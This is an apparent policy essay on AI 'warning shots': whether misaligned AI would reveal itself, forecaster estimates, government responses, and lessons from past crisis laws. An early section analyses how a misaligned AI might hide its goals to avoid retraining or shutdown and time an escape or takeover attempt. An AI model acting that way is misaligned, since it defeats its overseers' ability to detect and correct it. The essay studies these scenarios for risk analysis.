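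People can agree beforehand on what would count as a warning shot. A reply to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests describing a demonstration to politicians or military officers before anyone runs it, and asking them to agree that something would have to be done if it succeeded. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives quite exact criteria for a "power-seeking" warning shot. Developers must try, by 2050, to disable an AI system that cost more than $5 million, and their reason must be that the system has done something such as hacking, taking control of financial accounts or spreading copies of itself.

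This removes the circularity, because anyone can check whether the event has happened without asking who found it convincing. But people may not react as they said they would, and two people may agree to the same words with different events in mind. If the event is an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures a glitch that only technically qualifies. So far, we have only people's own predictions of how they would respond. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates in the way they predicted.

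A trigger written into law relies less on people keeping their word, because the stronger measure takes effect unless legislators vote to stop it. But legislators have to pass the trigger before the event, when they are least convinced they need it.

### Why there might be no warning at all

The argument for expecting no warning assumes that an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. If no such system ever exists, there will be no AI takeover to warn about, though misuse and ordinary accidents could still do great harm. The argument also assumes the system knows that people would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered its goals, which gives it a reason to hide them.

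It must then be able to hide them, in every test and in daily use. This is doubtful because AI abilities develop unevenly. A model might be able to plan an escape before it can lie consistently or judge who is watching. The survey by McCaslin and colleagues asked AI experts, most of them very worried about extinction, how likely it was that a costly incident would happen by 2030 and that developers or other experts would then conclude that a top company's system had behaved deceptively. Only five experts answered, and they put the chance at 66 per cent, so they did not expect every system to hide its deception.

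The next step in the argument is that the system prefers to wait until it can win. Waiting makes sense if its goals will survive that long, but companies retrain and replace their models often. Suppose a system would be certain to succeed in three years, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that a model with its goals will still be running then. An attempt today with a 15 per cent chance of success would be the better gamble, and it would fail 85 per cent of the time, quite possibly in public. Retraining can also make warning shots less likely, because developers who penalise the misbehaviour they notice may end up with models that are better at avoiding notice.

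The danger stays hidden only if every system with unintended goals waits to act. If 100 systems each had a 2 per cent chance of acting too early, and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 87 per cent. Copies of the same model are likely to make similar decisions, so the true figure could be much lower. Some AI agents have already visibly misbehaved, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

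Finally, the argument assumes that once a system acts, events move too fast for anyone to respond. This depends on how much time passes between AI becoming able to cause serious trouble and becoming able to win. If it is years, people will probably see several failed attempts, but if it is weeks, the first alarming attempt may succeed. The most dramatic warnings may come especially late, because a system that could kill many people on its own would probably already be able to spread and survive without human help.

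Uneven abilities and frequent retraining make a complete absence of warnings less likely. But the failures they lead to would come from systems that are not yet very capable, and Gwern expects people to laugh at such clumsy failures and patch them. The failures may also happen inside a company, where outsiders never hear of them. So uneven abilities and frequent retraining are mainly a reason to expect weak warnings, and much less of a reason to expect a clear one.

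### Whether a warning means more risk or less

Forecasters have often expected the world to be less safe after a warning shot, even though people may respond to it in ways that reduce the risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews, then asked eight superforecasters and small random groups of experts how likely the most promising events were and how each would change their estimates.

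On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at 17 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.25 per cent. The table shows how much each event would multiply these estimates.

| Warning shot | Probability (experts) | Multiplier (experts) | Probability (superforecasters) | Multiplier (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, housing or the internet, by 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | 16% | 13.4 |
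| A top company's AI behaves deceptively, by 2030 | 66% | 1.1 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 54% | 1.4 | 38% | 2.4 |

A multiplier of 1.9 would raise the experts' average risk estimate from 17 to about 32 per cent. These numbers are fragile, because only five experts answered each of the three questions. The superforecasters' multiplier of 13.4 comes almost entirely from one person, whose estimate would rise a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 per cent, while the other seven would not change theirs on average.

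The figures also don't show that warning shots cause extinction. An event can be evidence that AI is dangerous and still lead people to take useful precautions. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 2 per cent risk. An alarming incident occurs in 60 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 10 per cent of the safe ones, and the precautions that follow always cut the risk by a quarter. Before anyone knows whether an incident will occur, the overall risk is 18 per cent. After an incident it is 26 per cent, because the incident shows that we are probably in a dangerous world. A forecaster who believed all this would report a multiplier of 1.4, even though the incident lowered the risk in every world where it occurred.

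The answer can easily change, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The worried group considered two separate events in which AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people. In quick forecasts of about ten minutes, the group's median estimate of the risk was 37 per cent if this happened and 23 per cent if it did not. On a similar question that took about an hour, the median was 17 per cent if it happened and again 23 per cent if it did not. The researchers attributed the lower figure mostly to the strong response that participants expected from society.

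So the risk after a warning shot is a poor guide to how much good the warning did. In the previous section's table of invented numbers, risk was lowest in the scenario with a clear warning, but the real order could be different because the worlds that produce clear warnings may also have the most dangerous AI.

The absence of a warning is just as hard to interpret. If developers had not needed to disable a power-seeking system by 2050, the experts would have multiplied their estimate by 0.6, to about 10 per cent. That reduction is reasonable for anyone who expects dangerous systems to reveal that they are dangerous, but someone who accepts the argument that there will be no warning would find the absence much less reassuring.

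## What governments would do without the policy

The better governments would respond without a policy, the less the policy adds, so some people conclude that early work is redundant if a clear warning shot comes. Their argument assumes that governments will notice the event, respond strongly, address the right danger and act in time. If all four assumptions hold, advocates should concentrate on the scenarios with a weak warning or none, where governments will do less by default.

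A clear warning shot satisfies the first premise by definition, so the argument depends on the other three.

### Strong, well aimed and in time

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online essay, predicts that governments would respond to a major AI disaster with rules at least as burdensome as the approval process for new drugs. It argues that people saw COVID-19 as a natural misfortune, but an AI disaster would have a culprit, probably a large technology company that politicians already enjoy attacking. One commenter agreed about large disasters but doubted that small ones, which weaker AI systems are more likely to cause, would have the same effect.

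A strong response can still be misdirected. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist tricks an AI model into helping with a bioweapon. AI companies might then argue that the remedy is to build smarter AI, which would have seen through the trick. Another commenter on the essay about curtailing research feared that members of Congress would choose criteria that make sense to them and unknowingly outlaw some of the most promising approaches to safety.

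The last premise is that governments will act in time. A 2026 analysis of AI regulation measured how long China, the EU, the UK and the United States took to bring binding rules into force for six new AI capabilities. China's median was about 10 months by one count and 31 by another. The EU's was at least 32 months. The UK and the United States had too few binding rules by the end of 2025 to calculate a median. Governments usually recognised a new capability quickly but were slow to turn that recognition into law.

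These delays followed new products, and legislators would probably move faster after a disaster. But a warning can come early enough for an emergency order and still be too late for a statute that takes three years. The quickest response in the analysis came from Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT about 120 days after its launch. Italy could act that quickly because the EU had passed a strong privacy law years earlier.

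### Barnett's forecast

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made a broader case for trusting the default response. He argued that many stories of AI catastrophe wrongly assume society will pay no attention until it is too late. That year President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted an international summit and leading AI scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this happened when AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy.

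Barnett expected rules to tighten as AI became more powerful, and gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulated environment, or question many slightly altered copies in the hope that one is honest. If Barnett is right, campaigns that only raise the alarm are largely redundant, and effort should go into designing the rules well and into problems that governments might neglect, such as the values of AI systems drifting over the long term.

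Several readers replied that people worried about AI had worked for years to bring about the events of 2023, so the lesson might be to do more of the same. Another reader suggested looking at places where such people had less influence. China adopted rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and the EU proposed its AI Act before most politicians had heard of existential risk from AI. But China's testing standard did not focus on catastrophic risks, whereas parts of Biden's order clearly did. This comparison suggests that governments will regulate AI without much prompting, but that deliberate effort affects which dangers they regulate. However, China and the United States differ in many other ways.

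Barnett saw little value in predicting what would happen without these campaigners, since they would almost certainly intervene. This is reasonable for a single campaigner, because what governments would do by default already depends on everyone else's work. It doesn't hold for the campaigners as a group, because if they all stopped in the belief that rules were coming anyway, governments might not make the rules.

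The forecast runs until 2035 and could still prove correct, but events in its first two years went against it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That August, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), from the same book supplement, judged that no government had come close to a serious response. It cited a policy adviser who found that Congress generally did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. The book calls for a worldwide halt, so its bar for a serious response is high. EU law, however, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI considers this duty particularly valuable because regulators may otherwise be unable to enforce the rest of the law.

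The outlook for frontier AI legislation in the United States improved in 2026 with the three bills in Congress, though none had passed by early December. Some of this interest followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence of what governments do without such a warning.

*Warning shots*, an essay written after the break-in, gives another reason for optimism. In other fields, politicians could wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once they realise this, they should treat AI as seriously as a possible war. A commenter objected that most people form such beliefs emotionally and rarely learn from abstract predictions. The argument holds only if politicians accept the danger before they see it, and in 2025 most of Congress apparently did not.

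### Rules without a disaster

The 2026 analysis that measured delays also studied what drives AI regulation, using a database of worldwide news coverage, Google search trends and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, regulatory events occurred about every seven months. Afterwards they occurred monthly, although AI had caused no major disaster. News coverage was unusually positive during this period. Governments may therefore respond to a technology's prominence as well as its apparent danger. If so, they will do something by default even in the no-warning scenario.

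However, the evidence is thin. The monthly rates imply only about 50 events, and the list includes events of any kind, so the count measures how active regulators were, not how strict. The EU had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so part of the later surge was already coming, though ChatGPT did prompt legislators to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The statistical tests could not establish whether public attention leads to regulation or whether attention, coverage and regulation happened to rise together.

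### The case that a warning changes little

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, the AI researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), argues that governments are unlikely to deal well with the dangers of AI because they failed an easier test after COVID-19. They did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though few people had a stake in it. AI has far richer supporters, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

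Rob Bensinger added in a comment that officials would also have to make a larger leap of imagination with AI than with viruses. A virus that may have leaked from a laboratory is much like one that did, whereas an AI system weak enough to give an early warning has much less in common with a superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that governments are large and inconsistent, and can fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one. Kokotajlo thought the pandemic, as only one example, left perhaps a 10 per cent chance that governments would act sanely on AI. Kaj Sotala was less hopeful because many people want AI, and recalled research by Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them.

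The critique of warning shots as "cavalry" focuses on confusion after a disaster. It describes a hypothetical AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimise suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, the public has lost interest, and some commentators are asking whether the patients should have been kept alive.

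These pessimists draw different conclusions. The cavalry critique calls for more public campaigning, so that people will understand a warning when it comes. Soares would rely less on governments. A commenter on the essay about curtailing research thought the decisive work was the "slow, unsexy earlier work" on the technical problem of making AI systems safe. This commenter said a warning would turn failure into success only if we were already very close to success.

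The default response also includes what companies do. Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, told So8res that they had mainly hoped a warning would change how AI companies behave. Thomas Larsen estimated an 80 per cent chance that people would respond to a warning shot by shifting resources to safety and developing AI more cautiously, and a 70 per cent chance that this would be enough if they did. Together these give a 56 per cent chance of success after a warning.

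Eli Lifland, whose estimates for Plans A to D appeared earlier, answered the same post with a much lower figure. Lifland gave a 50 per cent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35 per cent chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out, and a 5 per cent chance that the plan would then avert a catastrophe. Together these give less than a 1 per cent chance of success after a warning. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lifland considered only worlds that would otherwise be doomed, while Larsen did not subtract the successes that would have happened anyway. Both were quick guesses, but they also reflect a disagreement. Larsen expected AI researchers to change course more or less by themselves, while Lifland thought somebody would need to have prepared a plan.

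### Why uncertainty favours preparation

*Preparing for a warning shot* takes a middle position. It argues that the response to a warning could be good or bad, and that this is a reason to prepare, since preparation might decide which. Governments and companies could also commit to a response before they know whose interests it will hurt, which would help counteract panic and wishful thinking later.

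A simple calculation shows why the middle position gives preparation the most value. Assume that a shelf-ready bill changes the result only if legislators want to act and would otherwise pass a bad law. An optimist sees a 90 per cent chance that they will want to act and a 90 per cent chance that their own law would be good, which gives the bill a 9 per cent chance of making a difference (0.9 × 0.1). A pessimist puts both chances at 10 per cent and also gets 9 per cent (0.1 × 0.9). They value the bill equally, although the optimist thinks it is unnecessary and the pessimist thinks it is hopeless. Someone who puts the two chances at 60 and 30 per cent respectively should expect the bill to matter 42 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7).

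The calculation assumes that legislators will choose the prepared bill over a bad one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some reason to expect this, since the policies that pass after a crisis are often those that are ready and look easy. The same advantage would apply to a bill prepared by an AI company.

People who have planned for a warning may also be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence so that they can use their plans. If they do this too often, legislators will stop listening, and the default response to a real warning will be weaker than if nobody had prepared.

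### Substitutes and complements

Early work can be a substitute for a later response, meaning it does the same job, or a complement, meaning it makes the response work better. A stronger response makes substitutes less valuable and complements more valuable. The argument that early work is redundant depends on the assumption that all of it is a substitute.

The table compares two policies after a clear warning shot. Binding rules make companies adopt safety standards now, and a strong government response would impose much the same standards later. An expert agency has skilled staff and access to company data, but it can't order companies to do anything until legislators give it the power. The numbers are invented and show the risk of catastrophe in per cent.

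| | Government responds weakly | Government responds strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 20 | 12 |
| Binding rules | 16 | 11 |
| Expert agency | 19 | 7 |

Binding rules are a substitute for a strong government response, because they remove four points of risk if the response is weak but only one if it is strong. The agency is a complement to a strong response. It removes one point if the response is weak and five if it is strong, because its staff know where to aim the new powers.

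The better choice depends on how likely a strong government response is. If the chance is 20 per cent, binding rules are worth 3.4 points and the agency 1.8. At 70 per cent, the rules are worth 1.9 and the agency 3.8. The two are equal at about 43 per cent. Someone who shares Barnett's confidence in governments still has good reason to work early, but on the agency. The rules are the better choice for those who share Soares's doubts, if the rules have any chance of passing.

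Early policies can also change how likely a strong response is. Legislators who have already created an agency might feel they have dealt with AI, much as Hashim fears that Anthropic's weak bill could forestall a stronger one. The agency would have no net benefit if it lowered the chance of a strong response from 70 per cent to about 38 per cent.

Technical understanding is probably a complement to government action. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that NASA could learn from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it without finding out exactly what went wrong. A government could order developers to fix the cause of an accident, but the order would achieve little if nobody could find the cause.

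Policies of the same kind can substitute for later government action or complement it, depending on their details. A binding rule that makes companies limit what their AI systems can do would lose much of its value if the government imposed the same limits after an accident. But a rule requiring them to keep records of what their systems do would become more valuable, because investigators could use the records to trace the accident's cause.

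## When crises in other fields produced laws

Congress has not yet passed a law in response to an AI accident, so evidence about how useful it is to have a bill ready after an accident has to come from other fields. Political scientists have long studied why some disasters change the law, and the histories of several American statutes on drugs, oil, accounting, terrorism and banking are well known.

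### Why attention comes and goes

The idea of a legislative window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how health and transport issues reached the federal government's agenda and published his theory in 1984. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon saw policymaking as three more or less separate processes, which he called streams, and rejected the textbook order in which officials notice a problem, ask for options and choose the best one. In the problem stream, events and statistics draw attention to an issue. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals, share them with one another and revise them. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood give officials a reason to act or not. Major change needs all three streams to come together, and they rarely stay together for long.

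Attention can move to a new problem within days, but a workable proposal may take years because specialists have to assess whether it would work, what it would cost, and whether voters and elected officials could accept it. So advocates prepare their proposals first. Kingdon described them as "waiting for problems to float by to which they can attach their solutions". Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may stay interested in a problem only if they know a solution exists. If that is right, having a bill ready also makes a window somewhat more likely to open, a benefit that the invented example earlier left out.

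Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close: the problem seems to have been fixed, the effort seems to be going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal wins. A ready bill helps with the last of these but does little when a key senator retires. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that windows can also close before a solution has enough evidence, which is a reason to test a measure as well as draft it.

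The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome, because its users can explain a bill's passage by saying the streams came together and its failure by saying one was missing. Cairney later argued that the flexible metaphor is the approach's weakness as well as its supposed strength, and that most scholars apply it superficially. The theory does direct attention to the right dispute, though, which is over how to understand the problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way, as they can after a weak warning shot.

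*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, and that can reveal the possibility of future harm. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and congressional testimony. The severity of an event explained only part of what followed. A standing community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group for much of the period, and hearings about them dealt mostly with relief for the victims. After oil spills and nuclear accidents, organised opponents fought over what the event meant.

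Birkland's data therefore suggest preparing people as well as draft bills, because after an AI accident somebody has to persuade legislators that a bill addresses what went wrong.

Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) was more pessimistic about how long attention lasts. In its account, experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them very confident that somebody can fix things quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. A modern example is public interest in gun laws, which generally fades within a month of a mass shooting, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

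But Downs thought that agencies and programmes created during the alarm "almost always persist" and keep having some effect. An advocate who believes this should write into a bill things that will outlast public interest, such as an expert agency, a dedicated fund or a reporting duty. Downs's own example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, but Congress replaced it within three years. Some of its programmes, including Head Start for young children, still exist.

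### Six statutes

The table measures each delay from the date when the event became widely known in the United States to the president's signature.

| Event | Time to the law | Draft or sponsor beforehand | What the crisis changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | 8½ months: Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A bill before Congress since 1933, sponsored by Senator Copeland | Added a safety check before a new drug could go on sale |
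| Thalidomide, July 1962 | 3 months: Drug Amendments | Senator Kefauver's bill, which began as a drug-pricing measure | Revived strong testing rules, but not the price controls |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | 17 months: Oil Pollution Act | Liability bills, stalled since the mid-1970s | Broke the deadlock and added double hulls for tankers |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | 8 months: Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No complete bill, but older proposals on auditors | Created an audit regulator; a second scandal, at WorldCom, added tougher criminal penalties |
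| Terrorist attacks, September 2001 | 6 weeks: Patriot Act | No single bill, but a stock of powers the Justice Department had wanted | Passed many of them together, some with expiry dates |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | 22 months: Dodd-Frank Act | Separate proposals, including one for a consumer agency | Combined them in one law and added powers to wind down failing financial firms |

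The median delay is about eight months. The delays depend partly on the choice of starting date. Counting from thalidomide's withdrawal in West Germany in November 1961 would lengthen the thalidomide delay from three months to more than ten, and counting from WorldCom's disclosure would shorten the delay for Sarbanes-Oxley to five weeks. Even so, the two weeks that an earlier example allowed for a prepared AI bill look very optimistic, since the fastest of these laws took three times as long.

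The laws that had been in draft longest were not the fastest to pass after a crisis. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some 15 years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and still took another 17 months to pass a law. A bill that has waited that long usually has powerful opponents, who are still there after a disaster.

### Two drug laws

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked only the flavour, appearance and smell before shipping 240 gallons. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) puts the deaths at more than 100, many of them children with sore throats.

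Selling an untested drug was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not legally have seized it. Inspectors recovered all but about six gallons.

By then a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been in Congress for over four years. David Cavers, a law professor who helped write the first version, gave a detailed account in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, published soon after the law passed. He wrote that the drafters had to keep the FDA as an agency that acted against products already on sale, and he thought Congress would never have accepted a licensing system. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred new drugs from sale until the government had found them not unsafe. The Senate passed it without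 debate, and a similar clause went into the main bill. Earlier versions of the main bill had no such clause, and Cavers thought the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if one of them had been law.

The most important drug clause in the 1938 act was therefore not in the prepared draft. The deaths had little effect on the rest of the text. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, against the wishes of the bill's supporters. In June, apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, persuaded the House to let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend a food or drug regulation for the whole country. The Secretary of Agriculture said it would be better to keep the old law than to pass the bill with that provision, and House and Senate negotiators softened the provision. After an AI accident, legislators could likewise add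 a tough clause on whatever caused it and bargain over the rest of the bill as usual.

Cavers also admits that the drafters made a mistake by rushing to introduce a bill before the 1933 session ended. They consulted the food and drug trades without showing them any text, and Copeland introduced the bill without having read all of it. The resulting suspicion never fully went away, and Cavers thought a few more months of consultation would have made the bill easier to pass. Releasing a draft too early, or without involving the people it affects, can create opposition that lasts for years.

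The 1938 clause was already protecting Americans when thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Few American children were affected, although the manufacturer had given samples to doctors.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly because of their prices. His bill would have limited drug patents and tightened testing. According to Xconomy's *The Enduring Success of a Healthcare Radical*, the Kennedy administration held a secret meeting with senators and the drug industry, then put forward its own bill, which dropped the patent terms and gutted the provisions on safety and effectiveness. Within three months of the *Washington Post* publishing the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, Congress passed a law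 that required companies to prove a drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't object in time.

Congress did not restore the patent provisions to Kefauver's bill. Thalidomide had nothing to do with prices, so it gave him no new argument for controlling them. Greene and Podolsky note in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* that many of the issues behind the deleted provisions still trouble people who want affordable medicines.

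### Oil, fraud, terrorism and banking

When the Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, earlier bills on oil-spill liability were stuck in Congress, mainly over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. The same dispute now divides supporters of AI legislation. After the spill, Congress left the state laws in place, raised the limits on what shipowners could owe and required new tankers to have double hulls. It also made usable a fund for oil-spill costs that it had set up in 1986 but had not allowed to collect or spend money.

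Seventeen months is far longer than Downs would expect public alarm to last, but further accidents helped sustain it. Over two days in June 1989, ships spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston, and in February 1990 oil from a tanker fouled beaches in southern California.

A second shock also helped reforms pass after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. By April 2002 the House had passed a fairly mild bill. A stronger one from Senator Paul Sarbanes left committee on 18 June. A week later the telecoms company WorldCom admitted it had hidden $3.8 billion in expenses, and in July the Senate passed the Sarbanes bill by 97 votes to 0. Parts of the bill had a long history. In 2000, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission had tried to stop accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, but had settled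 for a weaker rule.

The Patriot Act also drew on older proposals. It expanded the government's powers to monitor communications, obtain records and share intelligence. The Justice Department had asked for some of these powers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and Congress had turned several of them down. In October 2001 the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a compromise with more safeguards, but House leaders replaced it with a text much closer to the Senate's, and members voted on it within hours.

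In April 2008 two Treasury officials wrote a short plan, known as "Break the Glass", for rescuing the banks if the financial crisis got worse. After Lehman Brothers failed in September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal based on the plan's main idea, buying troubled mortgage assets. The House rejected an expanded version, and Congress passed a revised one 18 days after Lehman's collapse. Officials soon used the money to buy shares in banks instead, an alternative the plan had also discussed, so the plan's analysis proved more useful than its first recommendation.

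Dodd-Frank, the permanent reform, took 22 months. It created a consumer protection agency much like one law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. It also left agencies to write several hundred detailed rules, and banks kept lobbying over them long after most voters had stopped paying attention.

### Did the drafts get the laws passed?

After September 11, Congress would almost certainly have passed some anti-terrorism law that autumn even without older proposals to draw on, so those proposals mostly affected what the law contained.

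Histories of the 1938 act disagree about how much public pressure mattered to its passage. FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* says that the public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) describes it as hard to say whether the bill could have passed without public support. But Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The industries feared that killing the bill would make consumers suspicious of their products, so they aimed for a weak law. Cavers also thought the public barely knew about the bill. The *New York Times* apparently mentioned it on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

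Cavers admits bias but was close to the events and follows the bill vote by vote, so this account deserves more weight than the shorter ones, though it doesn't fully contradict them. The deaths could have sped up a law that was coming anyway, and they certainly made its drug provisions stronger. Congress might even have enacted the new safety check without the five-year-old bill, since the Senate had passed Copeland's separate version so easily.

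Having a draft bill ready probably made the most difference in 1962. Thalidomide harmed unborn children, a danger unrelated to whether it worked as a sedative. Legislators starting from scratch that summer would probably have written a law about safety. The law they passed required proof of effectiveness because Kefauver had spent years arguing for it.

In both crises, a weaker bill was also competing for passage, the administration's in 1962 and the House's in 2002. If WorldCom had confessed in April instead of June, the House bill might have been the only one ready for a vote.

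In these cases, a prepared draft seems to have affected the content of a law more than its chance of passing, so its benefit depends heavily on how good it is. A draft that is worse than what legislators would have written themselves does harm.

### Were the fast laws worse?

The law professor Roberta Romano called Sarbanes-Oxley "quack corporate governance" in 2005, arguing that Congress had adopted ready-made ideas in a panic, though the available research gave little reason to think they would work. Much of the criticism of the law concerned section 404, which makes companies assess their internal financial controls and pay an auditor to check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission had expected compliance to cost an average company about $91,000 a year. A survey of large companies put the first-year cost at more than $4 million.

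The law's defenders reply that the costs fell as companies and auditors gained experience, and that investors got more reliable accounts. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed the research in 2014 and found signs that financial reporting had improved. They could not tell whether the benefits exceeded the costs, partly because the law applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, leaving few for comparison. In 2010, Congress exempted small companies from the audit requirement in section 404.

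Haste explains only some of this, because legislators already had a 1991 rule for large banks that resembled Section 404. But they lacked a good estimate of what Section 404 would cost other companies. Someone could have produced that estimate before Enron failed, and someone could still produce one for an AI bill before a crisis.

Critics of the Patriot Act point to abuses as well as the rushed vote. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found widespread misuse of national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without a judge's approval. The government also relied on section 215 of the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which this programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

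Supporters of the Patriot Act say that it removed barriers which had kept intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2003 that its internet surveillance provisions mostly updated older rules and in some ways protected privacy better. The law's quick passage also doesn't fully explain the phone records programme. A secret court first approved that use of section 215 in May 2006, two months after Congress, which had had more than four years to consider the section, renewed it. Secrecy probably did more harm than passing the original law within about six weeks of the September 11 attacks.

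Some critics make the same complaint about the 1962 drug law. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* presents Charles Hooper and David Henderson's argument that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects, and has caused deaths by keeping useful drugs off the market. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness was a poor match for thalidomide. The claim about deaths is harder to establish. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, but the number had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Patients also benefit when companies can't sell them drugs that don't work.

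Dodd-Frank took 22 months, yet people still dispute whether it did too much or too little. The six laws cover such different subjects that no one can separate the effect of speed from the effects of fear, secrecy or lobbying.

The Patriot Act took the useful precaution of setting sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Expiry dates make it easier to correct a mistake, but they also give opponents a second chance to defeat a law after the public has lost interest. An advocate who agrees with Downs will therefore want them on the riskiest powers and not on the agency that holds the expertise.

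### Only the cases that ended in a law

All six cases ended in a statute, so they are a poor guide to how often a crisis produces one. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) observes that scholars now commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. That may be true of most such statutes even if few crises lead to any law.

The same problem affects the evidence on drafts. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills each two-year term, so after almost any disaster somebody can find an earlier bill on the subject. Suppose such a bill exists for 90 per cent of crises and has no effect on whether a law passes. Then 90 per cent of the laws that follow crises will still have had an earlier draft, and a list of those laws will make preparation look essential.

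A fair test would start with disasters and count what followed, as Birkland did. It would also include crises after which Congress did nothing, and bills that were ready at the time but still failed.

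## When crises produced no law, or an ill-aimed one

This history should include failures as well as successful laws. After the Sandy Hook school shooting and after COVID-19, Congress had detailed proposals ready but passed little that would have prevented a repeat.

### A bill six votes short

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, to extend background checks to more gun buyers, including those at gun shows and online. It got 54 of the 60 votes it needed (Roll Call, *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal*, 2013). The Senate majority leader supported the amendment but switched his vote to "no" because the rules would then let him call another vote.

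According to CBS News' *Background checks voted down; Senate gun bill in peril*, the sponsors of the Senate's background-check bill had spent weeks negotiating wording that might attract Republicans. Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013) put opposition at about 10 per cent of the population. A majority of senators supported the bill, but it fell short of the 60 votes it needed. Most AI bills would also need 60 votes.

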